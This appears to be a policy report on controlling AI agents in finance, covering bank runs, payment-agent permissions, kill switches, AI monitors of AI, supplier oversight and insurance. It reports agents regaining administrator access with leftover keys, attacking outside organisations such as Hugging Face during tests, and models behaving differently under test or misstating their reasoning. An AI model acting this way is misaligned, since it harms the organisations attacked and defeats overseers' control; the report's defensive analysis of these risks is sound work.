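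Stablecoins can suffer runs too. In March 2023, Circle had $3.3 billion of the reserves behind its USDC token at Silicon Valley Bank. On the Saturday after the bank closed, USDC fell to about 87 cents, and it recovered only after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits on Sunday. An agent that had moved its owner's cash from a shaky bank into USDC that week would have been exposed to Silicon Valley Bank's failure. Authorities often use weekends to arrange rescues while banks are shut, but agents can sell stablecoins all weekend.

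### What Barr's safeguards would change

Barr called for strict authentication of agents, proof that the customer consented to each specific action, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on rules and values. Requiring consent for each transfer would slow a run the most. In the example, if the agents' owners approved their transfers at a steady pace over four hours, the bank's cash would last about two hours instead of five minutes. Owners who want to leave could still approve their transfers, and two hours helps only a bank that has already arranged to borrow against its loans. Silicon Valley Bank had not prepared well enough, according to supervisory reviews cited by Rajan and Ruaño.

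## What controls can firms put on their agents?

Most of Barr's safeguards also appear in the twelve practices that the Financial Stability Board proposed in June 2026 for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Four concern the whole organisation: strategy, clear responsibilities, a risk framework with records of each use of AI, and keeping skills and rules up to date. The other eight cover risk assessment, choice of model, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and suppliers. The Board calls the practices a menu from which firms can choose according to their size and risks.

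In its reply to the Board, JPMorgan Chase said that many practices for governing agents "remain nascent" and that firms apply them unevenly. It asked for descriptions concrete enough to use but not overly prescriptive. The final report in October kept all twelve practices. According to DIGIT, it added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that it also calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The June draft had already suggested approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original task.

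The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) sound practices for responsible AI adoption are not binding, but Skadden expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). They mainly address firms' own use of AI. In its June press release, the FSB (2026) said it had not developed the practices for the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help with those risks.

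### Finding the agents and ranking them

A firm can't control an agent it doesn't know about, and employees sometimes use AI tools without permission. Some large banks therefore keep a central inventory of their AI systems. For each agent, the inventory lists its components, its safeguards and the tools it can use. The most advanced firms "certify" an agent for defined uses and record those uses in the inventory. Some banks that use less AI still rely on spreadsheets.

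The Financial Stability Board recommends ranking each use of AI separately by materiality (how much the firm depends on it) and risk (how much harm it could do). An agent that files meeting notes has low materiality, because staff could easily do without it. But if it can also open the customer database, its risk is high. A firm that ranked agents only by materiality would give this one the lightest checks. The ranking needs updating when an agent gets new tools or takes over more important work.

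### Following one payment instruction

The Dubai Financial Services Authority regulates Dubai's international financial centre. Its discussion paper *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) examines cyber resilience along four dimensions: speed, reach, authority and trust. Authority concerns whether a firm controls the outcomes it intends as well as the actions it permits.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent receives an emailed invoice for $48,000 from a regular supplier, but a thief has changed the account number.

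The agent has to prove its identity before it can pay. If it used an employee's password, the payment system couldn't distinguish the agent from the employee, and the records would show the employee as the payer. Stephen T, who responded to the Board's consultation as an individual, recommends giving each agent a unique identity and an accountable owner. The agent can then have its own login, which works only for the current task and expires within minutes.

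A hijacked agent still has a genuine login, so the company also has to restrict what the login allows. The Board recommends giving agents, and any sub-agents they start, only the access they need for a task ("least privilege"). For example, the company could have one agent read invoices and strangers' emails without access to payments, and a second agent make payments after seeing only a short form with the supplier, amount and account number.

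Whether the theft succeeds depends on how the permission is worded. If the agent may pay approved suppliers up to $50,000, this payment goes through, even though the company didn't intend it. The payment would fail if the company instead allowed payments only to the account number already on file and let only an employee change that number.

Hard limits reduce the damage if a permission turns out to be too loose. The Board suggests requiring one or two people to approve payments above a set value. With a threshold of $25,000, the false invoice would need an employee's approval, but two payments of $24,000 would not. The payment system therefore has to add up payments to the same recipient. It also has to do this across agents, since 200 agents with a daily cap of $50,000 each can together send $10 million a day. The cap must be built into the payment system, not just written in the agent's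 instructions. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, halts and limits outside the model prevented most of the extra fall in prices.

An employee who approves a payment prepared by an agent needs to see the original invoice and a warning if the account number is new. Someone who sees only the agent's summary, such as "regular supplier, amount matches order", will probably approve the payment.

If the money goes to the thief, a log should let investigators trace the payment back to the employee who approved it, the agent that sent it, the version of its model and the original email. The Board suggests recording the agent's reasoning as well as the data and tools it used, but acknowledges that a language model may describe one set of steps while following another. The record of tools is therefore better evidence. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Staff can also use logs to spot trouble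 early, for example when an agent searches databases that its task doesn't require.

### Stopping an agent and cleaning up

Suppose an agent starts paying false invoices at a rate of 20 a minute, averaging $5,000 each. If staff take ten minutes to stop it, the company loses $1 million. A spending limit of $250,000 an hour would cut the loss to a quarter of that, even if staff reacted no faster. The company would still need a kill switch, because the agent could otherwise send another $250,000 in the next hour.

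A kill switch has to work without the agent's cooperation. It has to disable the agent's login and stop its sub-agents and queued payments, as well as close its program. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access to a package store with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

The Board's definition of a kill switch ranges from a complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. A gradual return is useful if staff can no longer do all the work by hand. For example, if an agent makes 3,000 payments a day, ten employees who can each make 20 an hour will complete only 1,600 in an eight-hour day. Managers may therefore hesitate to stop the agent, so a firm should decide in advance who can stop it and which payments staff will make first.

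Wang and Saxena cite Wolters Kluwer's figure that 72% of US banks lack kill switches or reporting procedures, but it is weaker than it sounds. According to Stephen T, the company's 2026 survey asked 230 banking professionals which area of AI risk their institution was least prepared for. About 34% chose kill switches and 38% chose reporting an AI failure to regulators, which together make 72%. The figure therefore counts people, not banks, and a bank could have a kill switch and still consider it a weak point. Wolters Kluwer also sells compliance software to banks, so it benefits if they feel unprepared.

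Stopping the agent leaves some payments half done. The Dubai Financial Services Authority includes unfinished work in recovery, which it says should restore confidence in a firm's records as well as its service. Staff can cancel payments that haven't left the company. If a payment has left but nobody has confirmed it, they need to check its status before resending it, or they may pay twice. To reverse a completed payment, they have to ask the recipient's bank to return the money, which a thief may already have withdrawn. Staff can sort payments this way only if the agent recorded each step before taking it.

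### Testing agents together

Two agents that each pass their tests can still cause trouble together. Suppose one agent pays invoices early to earn discounts whenever the company's current account holds more than $1 million. Another agent transfers money from savings whenever the balance falls below $1.2 million, to bring it back to that level. Tested alone, the first agent stops once it has spent the money above $1 million, and the second makes an occasional transfer. Together, they may empty the savings account to pay bills that aren't due for months.

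The Financial Stability Board recommends testing how agents interact both before and after deployment. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 20 agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Firms can start with agents that share an account, file or permission, because one agent's action there changes what the others see.

Staff should also try to make agents break their rules. In one of the Board's examples, a firm bars its first agents from financial accounts, and reviewers try to get the agents to enter those accounts anyway. The reviewers repeat the tests at different times because an agent may not behave the same way twice. UK firms can also use a shared library of scenarios to rehearse disruptions. In one scenario, added in 2026, a criminal uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls and create false staff accounts.

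### Rules that already bind trading programs

Regulators already require versions of many of these controls for trading programs. In the United States, the main requirement is the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so. In the European Union, a technical standard called RTS 6 applies to investment firms that trade using algorithms.

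| Control | US market access rule | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order goes out | Credit or capital limits, and checks on price, size and duplicates | Limits on price, order value, volume and number of messages |
| Kill switch | Not specifically required | Firm must be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Responsibility | Only approved people and accounts may trade | Firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order |
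| Monitoring | Staff receive immediate reports of completed trades | Alerts within five seconds of a problem |
| Testing and review | Yearly review, with certification by the chief executive | Yearly stress test at twice the highest volume of the past six months |

RTS 6 also limits how many times a strategy can repeat before the system switches it off, and a designated employee has to switch it back on. A similar limit could stop a payment agent that keeps retrying.

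These rules can cover AI agents as well as older programs. EU law counts a program as algorithmic trading if it decides details such as the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement. A US broker has to check a customer's order whether a person or an agent wrote it.

Firms don't always follow the rules. The US rule took effect in 2011, but a year later Knight Capital still hadn't connected its capital limits to the account that needed them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013, in the SEC's first case under the rule.

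Language models are also harder to test than ordinary trading programs, whose code a firm can leave unchanged after testing. A language model may react differently to a small change in wording. The Board also warns that suppliers may replace the underlying model without adequate notice, so a firm could be trading with a model it has never tested. Neither rule covers an agent that only makes payments.

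### Can AI monitor AI?

People can't check every step a large number of agents take. Suppose a bank's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day, with 200 steps each. If a person needs 30 seconds to check a step, the bank needs more than 200 full-time employees to check them all. The Financial Stability Board accepts that watching agents in real time becomes impractical as their use grows, and that monitoring "may need to be continuous or performed by AI".

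The Board lists six forms of oversight. People can approve every decision, step in only when necessary, or set the boundaries within which an agent works. AI can help people monitor agents by sending alerts. The last two forms are kill switches and ways for customers to challenge a decision. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* notes that the bank with the fraud-detection agent uses the most hands-on form, with people approving every rule. This is feasible because a new rule, unlike many payments, can wait for review.

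An AI monitor reduces the work but can overwhelm people with false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 200,000 daily steps are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful steps and 0.5% of harmless ones. It then catches 18 harmful steps and raises about 1,000 false alarms. One person could just about check all the alerts in a day, but only one in 57 would be real, so the reviewer might start dismissing them by habit. The Board advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends.

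Shankar S, another individual respondent, objects that in the Board's examples, people step in when an AI reports low confidence or detects a frustrated customer. The AI being overseen, or another AI, therefore determines when a person gets involved or what that person sees. An agent with high confidence that the false invoice was genuine would not trigger human review. Triggers based on facts outside the model, such as a new account number or a large amount, avoid this problem.

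Devin, in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, raises the objection that AI monitoring AI may reproduce correlated failures. Suppose a share *c* of an agent's harmful actions comes from a blind spot that the monitor has too, and the monitor misses a share *m* of the rest. The total share it misses is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*.

If *c* is 30% and *m* is 10%, the monitor misses 37% of harmful actions. Adding a second monitor built on the same model lowers this only to 30.7%, even if the two make their other mistakes independently. No number of such monitors can lower it below 30%, the kind of floor that Nagaraj and Lee's theory predicts. But adding a simple rule that catches half of what the first monitor misses would lower the total to 18.5%, so a crude check that works differently can help more than a second sophisticated monitor.

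These percentages are illustrative, but Kim, Garg and colleagues found such shared blind spots when one model graded others. Using a different model as the monitor should lower *c*, though probably not to zero.

Giving the monitor different information may help more. A monitor that reads the same false invoice as the agent may also accept the new account number, but one that compares the payment with the company's supplier records would detect the mismatch. This check is much easier than the agent's whole job, so even a weaker model could do it reliably. AI monitoring has already been useful, as when a language model helped Hugging Face detect the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

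Devin asks firms to test AI-assisted oversight and keep enough evidence to reconstruct what it did. One test is to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor misses. If it catches all of 100 planted actions, the firm can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of similar ones. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, the firm would need about 300 planted actions with no misses. The test covers only the kinds of harm that staff thought to plant, so it may not reveal other blind spots.

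Two other respondents criticise the framework more broadly. Chipo P argues that all twelve practices are administrative and leave each firm to verify its own AI. This is partly unfair, because the Board also recommends narrow permissions, audits independent of the development team, and no direct access to payment systems for agents. MSP Advisory says the Board describes the risks from agents precisely but governs them "with the weakest tools available". This criticism is stronger, because the Board makes the tougher controls optional, and a firm could follow its advice on AI monitoring without adopting them. AI monitoring is a reasonable extra safeguard, but a payment that nobody can reverse also needs a hard limit or a person's approval.

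### Suppliers and the risks no firm can see

Firms usually buy the models behind their agents, so some controls must be in the contract. The Financial Stability Board recommends terms that give firms information, rights to audit and notice of changes. Suppliers' published descriptions of their models help, but they rarely cover how a bank can safely connect a model to its own systems. If a supplier won't provide enough information, the firm can limit the model to low-risk tasks or choose a different model. For important uses, the Board also recommends an exit plan, such as switching to another supplier or doing the work by hand.

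Even a careful firm can misjudge how much it depends on one company. It might buy its payment agent, fraud checks and login service from three suppliers that all use the same cloud provider. The Dubai Financial Services Authority paper warns that having a variety of direct suppliers can hide this kind of shared exposure. The firm can ask its own suppliers what they rely on, but it can't find out how many other firms depend on the same provider.

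*Response to Consultation*, from Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, calls the Board's list of risks "comprehensive at the level of the individual institution". But controls that protect one institution can cause trouble when many use them at once, as the Dubai paper also points out. If 50 banks found the same flaw in a model and stopped their payment agents on the same morning, each would be acting sensibly, but payments between them could pile up.

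Exit plans have a similar weakness. Suppose 40 banks use the same supplier, and each plans to switch to the same backup, which has room for ten more customers. Each bank could test its plan alone and succeed, but if the supplier failed, the backup would have to turn 30 of them away. Someone would have to compare the banks' plans to discover this in advance, and banks don't normally see their competitors' plans.

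## What can regulators and central banks do about the system as a whole?

A regulator that collected the exit plans of all 40 banks would see that they rely on the same backup supplier, which can take on only ten of them. This wider view is called macroprudential. Macroprudential policy aims to keep the whole financial system stable, while microprudential policy aims to keep each firm sound. Authorities in the EU and the UK already oversee some of the large technology companies that banks depend on. Most other proposals for managing the risks of AI agents exist only in speeches, research and advisers' reports.

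### Why careful firms can build a fragile system

Suppose 20 banks can each build their payment agents on model A or model B. Model A saves a bank $1 million a year compared with model B. Each model has a 1% chance a year of a fault that stops every agent built on it, and the two models' faults are unrelated. When *n* banks stop at once, payments between them pile up, so each loses $4*n* million.

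If all 20 banks use model A, each can expect to lose 1% of $80 million, or $800,000 a year. If only one bank moved to B, it would cut its expected loss to $40,000, saving $760,000, but it would give up A's $1 million advantage, so it stays with A. Its move would also have saved the other 19 banks $40,000 each, or another $760,000 in total. Together, the banks would have saved $1.52 million at a cost of $1 million. Each bank judges its own risk correctly but ignores the harm its choice does to the others. Economists call this harm an externality.

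Speed creates the same problem. A fund whose agent reacts in one minute can sell before funds whose agents take four minutes. Once every fund has paid for one-minute agents, none has an advantage, and prices fall further because buyers have less time to arrive. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, this change roughly doubled the price drop in the largest crash.

### Pausing agents across a whole market

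One option is a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch for agents. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* whether markets need guardrails that could slow or halt all trading if faulty AI models set off a "market meltdown". The Bank is studying the question and has not proposed a rule.

Such a breaker could stop all trading or only trading by agents. US exchanges already stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. A halt for agents alone would let other investors keep buying, but exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents. EU law requires trading firms to flag orders generated by an algorithm. The flag identifies the algorithm but not the foundation model behind it. If it also included the model, an exchange could pause only the agents that run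 on a faulty model.

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a ten-minute halt on agents removed nearly all of the extra fall. But real traders may rush to sell before a halt begins. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the breaker from the next day. Agents that knew the threshold could sell even faster than people did. A halt also blocks agents that would have bought, as some of the Gemini agents did in the simulation. An attacker might also be able to close a market by setting off its breaker with a false story.

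Many markets have no central place to impose a halt. Adrian (2026), of the International Monetary Fund, warned that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets. Government bonds, for example, mostly trade directly between two parties. When UK pension funds had to sell such bonds quickly in September 2022, the Bank of England stopped the spiral of forced sales and falling prices by buying £19.3 billion of them. A circuit breaker for agents would therefore be most useful for shares and futures that trade on exchanges.

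### Overseeing the suppliers

A bank can't inspect a cloud company as thoroughly as a regulator can. The EU and the UK have each given their regulators the power to directly oversee critical third parties, which are suppliers that many financial firms depend on.

The EU's powers come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. That November, the EU's three financial supervisors designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and the telecoms company Orange. They began with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that they then considered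 how important each supplier was to the system and how easily its customers could replace it.

The supervisors can inspect a designated supplier and fine it for withholding information. They can only recommend changes to how it works. If the supplier ignores their recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it.

In July 2026 the UK Treasury designated its first critical third parties, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Many suppliers serve both the UK and EU markets, so authorities on both sides agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing them (Insurance Journal, 2026, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*).

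Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the UK list or the EU's 2025 list. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The existing designations may cover some models indirectly, because banks can use Claude through Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models through Microsoft's. But UK oversight applies only to specific systemic services, so a designated cloud company's AI models may fall outside it.

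Designating the model companies would still leave a gap, because UK oversight is "limited to the resilience of the services", according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. If a model were available every minute of the year but misread one kind of news, agents at 40 firms could all sell the same bonds and crash the market, even though the supplier had provided a resilient service.

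Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of DORA in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a summary of their December 2025 report for the ESRB's scientific advisers. They object that DORA covers critical suppliers only for cloud computing and does not consider the systemic risks these suppliers create. The first point is too strong, since DORA's list of critical suppliers includes Orange and Bloomberg. The second is right about the law's main purpose, which is to keep services running.

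### Stress tests with many agents

In a normal stress test, regulators check whether one bank could survive a recession or a market fall. This can miss the harm that banks do to one another by reacting in the same way. In a Bank of England exercise that ended in 2024, about 50 banks, insurers and funds described how they would respond to a market shock. They then learned how the others' responses had changed conditions, and answered again. Some funds had counted on loans that the banks said they would not make.

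AI agents would make such exercises easier in one respect, because authorities could test the agents themselves instead of asking managers what they would do. Breeden says the Bank, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Computers can also repeat a test far more often than people can. If a dangerous combination of reactions occurs in one run in 1,000, an exercise with two rounds will almost certainly miss it, but 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of finding it.

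The results will depend on how realistic the simulated market is. Gemini apparently recognised the 2013 tweet, and an agent that recognises a past crisis may handle the replay better than it would a new crisis. Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Firms would have to hand over agents whose instructions they regard as trade secrets, and a supplier could update the underlying model a month after the test. These tests are still research, and no authority yet requires firms to enter their agents in one.

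Breeden wants authorities to assume that cyberattacks are more likely to make several firms fail at once, and to strengthen their stress tests to match. She also asks whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during an attack. Ukraine's banks began something similar in 2022 with Power Banking, a shared network of branches that stayed open through wartime blackouts. Such backup would help customers even if nobody had foreseen the attack, but banks would have to pay for spare capacity that they hoped never to use.

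### Reporting incidents and dependence on models

Regulators need to know which firms depend on which models before they can measure common exposure. In the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Most relied on contracts and the suppliers' assurances.

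With fuller reports, a regulator could estimate how many models a market effectively depends on. If the models' shares of some activity are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the effective number is

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

The effective number of models accounts for how unevenly they are used. Three models with equal shares count as three, but if one has 80% and the others have 10% each, they count as about 1.5. The shares should be based on money or payments, not the number of systems. Even then, the count would overstate diversity, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

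The EU's compulsory registers of technology contracts could be a starting point for such a count. Banks also have to report serious technology incidents, within 36 hours in the United States. These reporting rules work better for a large failure at one bank than for a small fault at many. If the same model caused a minor payment error at 30 banks on the same day, each error might be too small to report, so nobody would connect them. Requiring banks to report near misses and name the model involved could fill this gap.

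Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why reports from banks would still be incomplete. A model's developer knows its limitations but not how a bank will use it. The bank may not know those limitations, and other companies may have adapted the model in between. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulation to cover the whole supply chain, with the bank still mainly responsible. They also argue that supervision after the event can no longer manage risk when agents act unpredictably. They are right about harm that nobody can undo, but a report on one bank's error can still prevent the same error at another bank.

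The main objection to detailed reporting is that a complete list of which banks depend on which models would show an attacker where a single fault could do the most damage. Authorities would have to protect the list as carefully as banks protect customers' accounts, and publish only totals.

### Capital, cash and a stake in the outcome

Cecchetti and colleagues mostly want to adjust existing tools. Their most urgent proposal is to recalibrate how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses, and how much they must hold in liquid assets to repay depositors who withdraw their money. They argue that AI could make cyberattacks more frequent and deposit runs faster, so rules based on slower events may require too little of both.

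The bank in the run example had cash of 20 and deposits of 100, of which agents controlled 30. Suppose a new rule required it to hold cash equal to all the deposits that agents controlled plus 10% of the rest. It would need 37, so it could pay out all 30 within five minutes and have 7 left. If loans earn 3 percentage points more than cash, holding the extra 17 in cash would cost the bank about 0.5 a year, or 5% of its capital of 10.

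Banks couldn't apply this rule today because they can't reliably tell which customers use agents. Regulators also have no record of how those customers' deposits behave in a crisis. If regulators guess too high, banks will lend less for no benefit. More capital or cash also would not restore a failed payment system.

The paper also proposes broader or more frequent circuit breakers, and disclosure by funds and insurers that let AI make decisions. More unusually, it proposes that AI suppliers bear part of the losses their models cause ("skin in the game"). In the example of 20 banks that all use model A, faults cost $16 million in an average year. If the supplier could halve the chance of a fault for $2 million a year, the banks would gain $8 million a year. The supplier would have a financial reason to do so only if it bore at least a quarter of the losses.

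Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that this would require very clear legal responsibility. A supplier will blame the bank's instructions, and the bank will blame the model. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in 2025, so the EU may not have a clear answer soon. All these measures are advice from researchers, and neither the ESRB nor any regulator has to adopt them.

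### Should authorities run their own AI?

Jon Danielsson and Bank of Canada economist Andreas Uthemann argue that rules written for people will be too slow for markets run by AI. They want authorities to build their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of banks. A supervisor could then query the banks' systems in advance about how they would react to a price fall, and combine the responses. The two economists also propose emergency loans that start automatically under set conditions, because a committee may need hours to approve a loan.

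Automatic lending could have saved the bank in the run example, which was short of cash by 10. If it had already pledged loans worth 12.5 to the central bank, which lends 80% of their value, it could have borrowed the 10 at once. But automatic lending could also rescue a bank that deserves to fail, and a bank that expects a loan has less reason to hold cash. Traders' agents might also learn the conditions that trigger the response and push prices towards them to profit from it.

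Cecchetti and colleagues support much of this programme. They want supervisors to have their own AI infrastructure if possible. Supervisors who rely on commercial tools may come to depend on the industry's assurances about itself, as happened with complex derivatives before the 2008 crisis. They suggest that EU authorities share the cost. They also warn that authorities would probably use only a few AI tools and might trust them too much.

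Danielsson has warned about this same risk of shared blind spots. Building a new foundation model would be very expensive and might not remove the risk, because capable models make similar errors. A supervisor could get an independent view more cheaply by giving several existing models information that no single bank has, such as the positions of all its competitors. The choice of model would then matter less.

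### Questions that the SEC has not answered in public

The United States has no equivalent of these European regimes for agents that trade on behalf of retail investors. On 23 June 2026 Foster and Sherman (2026), the senior Democrats on two House financial subcommittees, led a letter with 13 questions to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They asked whether the agency had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes, whether it had evaluated the risk of herding among agents trained on similar data, and whether its legal powers were sufficient.

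The hardest question for regulators is who is responsible when a customer connects another company's agent to a brokerage account. Brokers disclose that they don't supervise or audit such agents. SEC chair Paul Atkins said in May that the agency would hold firms accountable for the outcomes of the AI tools they deploy, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*. But if the broker provides the account, a developer provides the agent and the customer connects them, it is unclear which of them has deployed the tool.

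The letter asked for answers by 31 July, but the lawmakers were in the minority and could not force the SEC to respond. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August. The lawmakers also encouraged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive technology, which it had withdrawn in 2025. That seems unlikely under Chairman Atkins, who praised the agency in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026) for giving electronic trading systems room to develop in the late 1990s.

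Existing US rules limit the orders that each broker sends, but not what agents at different brokers do together. Flexibility is useful because a rule written for the agents of 2026 might not suit those of 2028, but the SEC could still collect figures on agents' accounts and trades without restricting anyone.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission has gone further with the companies that make the models. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's incidents, in which their agents attacked outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. The companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).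 The Commission asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

The European Commission plans formal investigations that could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A lawyer told The Next Web that a company can be fined solely for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers.

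The companies' strongest defence may be that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, so several lawyers think the Commission cannot act on the incidents. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

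The text of the law partly supports each side. Its exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real companies. But the law defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which doesn't describe an escape. The Commission's case looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol and for any Claude model that Anthropic already sold, because developers of the most capable models must manage risks such as loss of control once those models are on the market.

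If the exemption holds, the law will apply least to the models that are newest and least tested. But a broad reading of the Commission's powers might lead companies to run fewer dangerous tests or disclose less about them. Both companies published accounts of what went wrong, which helped outsiders learn from it.

Even a successful case under the AI Act would do little about herding or bank runs, because the Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks, not the spread of failures through the financial system. Banks would benefit mainly if developers contained their agents better.

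### Limits or diversity?

Researchers disagree about what authorities should do first. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring and network barriers can't lower the losses from a fault in a shared model. They argue that only preventing the harmful action or reducing dependence on that model can. Wang and Saxena, however, used halts and hard limits to stop crashes among 400 agents that all ran on the same model. They had found that mixing three models made almost no difference to the crash that followed a false headline.

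The type of harm explains much of the conflict. If agents sell at a steady rate over four minutes, a halt after 30 seconds prevents seven-eighths of the sales. But an agent that publishes a customer database has done all the harm before any alarm can sound. Nagaraj and Lee's result assumes this second kind of harm, which nobody can stop partway or reverse.

| Harm | Can someone stop it partway? | Can someone reverse it? | Most useful control |
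|---|---|---|---|
| Agents sell shares over several minutes | Yes | Partly: prices may recover, but sellers keep their losses | Halt and position limits |
| A bank holds large payments for an hour | Yes | Yes, until it releases them | Delay and approval |
| Agents send many stablecoin payments | Only the later ones | Rarely | Cap on the total |
| An agent publishes customer data | No | No | No permission to publish |
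| A shared model stops working | No | Service returns, but payments are late | A second supplier |

Hard limits can also lower Nagaraj and Lee's floor, because they are a form of prevention. In the earlier example, a shared fault made 1,000 agents destroy $5 million each, or $5 billion in total. If the payment system let each agent move only $100,000 before a person had to approve more, the same fault would cost at most $100 million, even with every agent on the same model. The limit has to work independently of that model, and firms shouldn't all buy it from one supplier, because a fault in the limit could then expose them all at once.

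Limits don't help when a model stops working. A bank that can't send payments then needs another way to send them, so diversity is essential.

Forcing banks to use different models could still do more harm than good. In the example of 20 banks, the cheapest arrangement has 16 on model A and four on model B. It costs $14.9 million a year, including the $1 million advantage that each of the four gives up by not using A, compared with $16 million if all 20 use A. An even split would cost $18 million, which is worse than leaving the banks alone. If half of each model's faults also affected the other, the 16–4 split would cost $17.4 million, and it would be cheapest for every bank to use A. This last case is a realistic concern because Kim, Garg and colleagues found evidence that good models often make the same mistakes.

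A regulator that assigned models would also push some banks towards products that are easier to hijack, and it would share the blame if one failed. In theory, it could instead charge each bank for the harm its choice adds to other banks. The right charge would produce the 16–4 split without the regulator telling any bank what to buy, but calculating it requires fault rates that nobody has measured.

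Some ways of increasing diversity have much smaller drawbacks. Cecchetti and colleagues favour competition policy, which could make it easier to enter the market or change supplier. Brokers can vary when agents act and the thresholds at which they sell, which reduced price falls in simulations by Wang and Saxena and by Kohli. For services that must not stop, such as payments, regulators could let banks use the best model day to day but require them to test a second supplier regularly. Regulators would also have to check that the second supplier has enough capacity for every bank that plans to use it.

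## Can losses from AI agents be insured?

To set a premium, insurers need to know how often models fail, and regulators need the same information to charge banks for the risk they add to the system. Some insurers now cover losses from AI agents, but only for modest amounts. They are least willing to cover the losses that matter most to the financial system, which come from a fault that affects thousands of customers at once.

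### What insurance does besides paying claims

An insurer has to pay for accidents, so it has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless customers more, refuse those who skip basic precautions, and learn from claims which precautions work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of US anaesthetists, whose insurers began pooling confidential malpractice claims to find out what was killing patients. Doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the project was probably a major cause.

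Cyber insurance has a weaker record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that insurers competed on price, enforced security requirements unevenly and paid ransoms that arguably funded further attacks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the US think tank CSIS, accepts this criticism and attributes the problems to insurers' inability to see inside their customers' systems. Insurers also can't see much of how customers use AI agents.

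### Why a shared fault is so expensive to insure

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 firms a policy that pays $1 million if an AI agent causes a serious loss. Each policy has a 1% chance of a claim each year, so claims average $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, they total between $4 million and $17 million in more than 97 years out of 100. If one shared fault triggers every claim, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer typically pays nothing for decades and then $1 billion in a single year.

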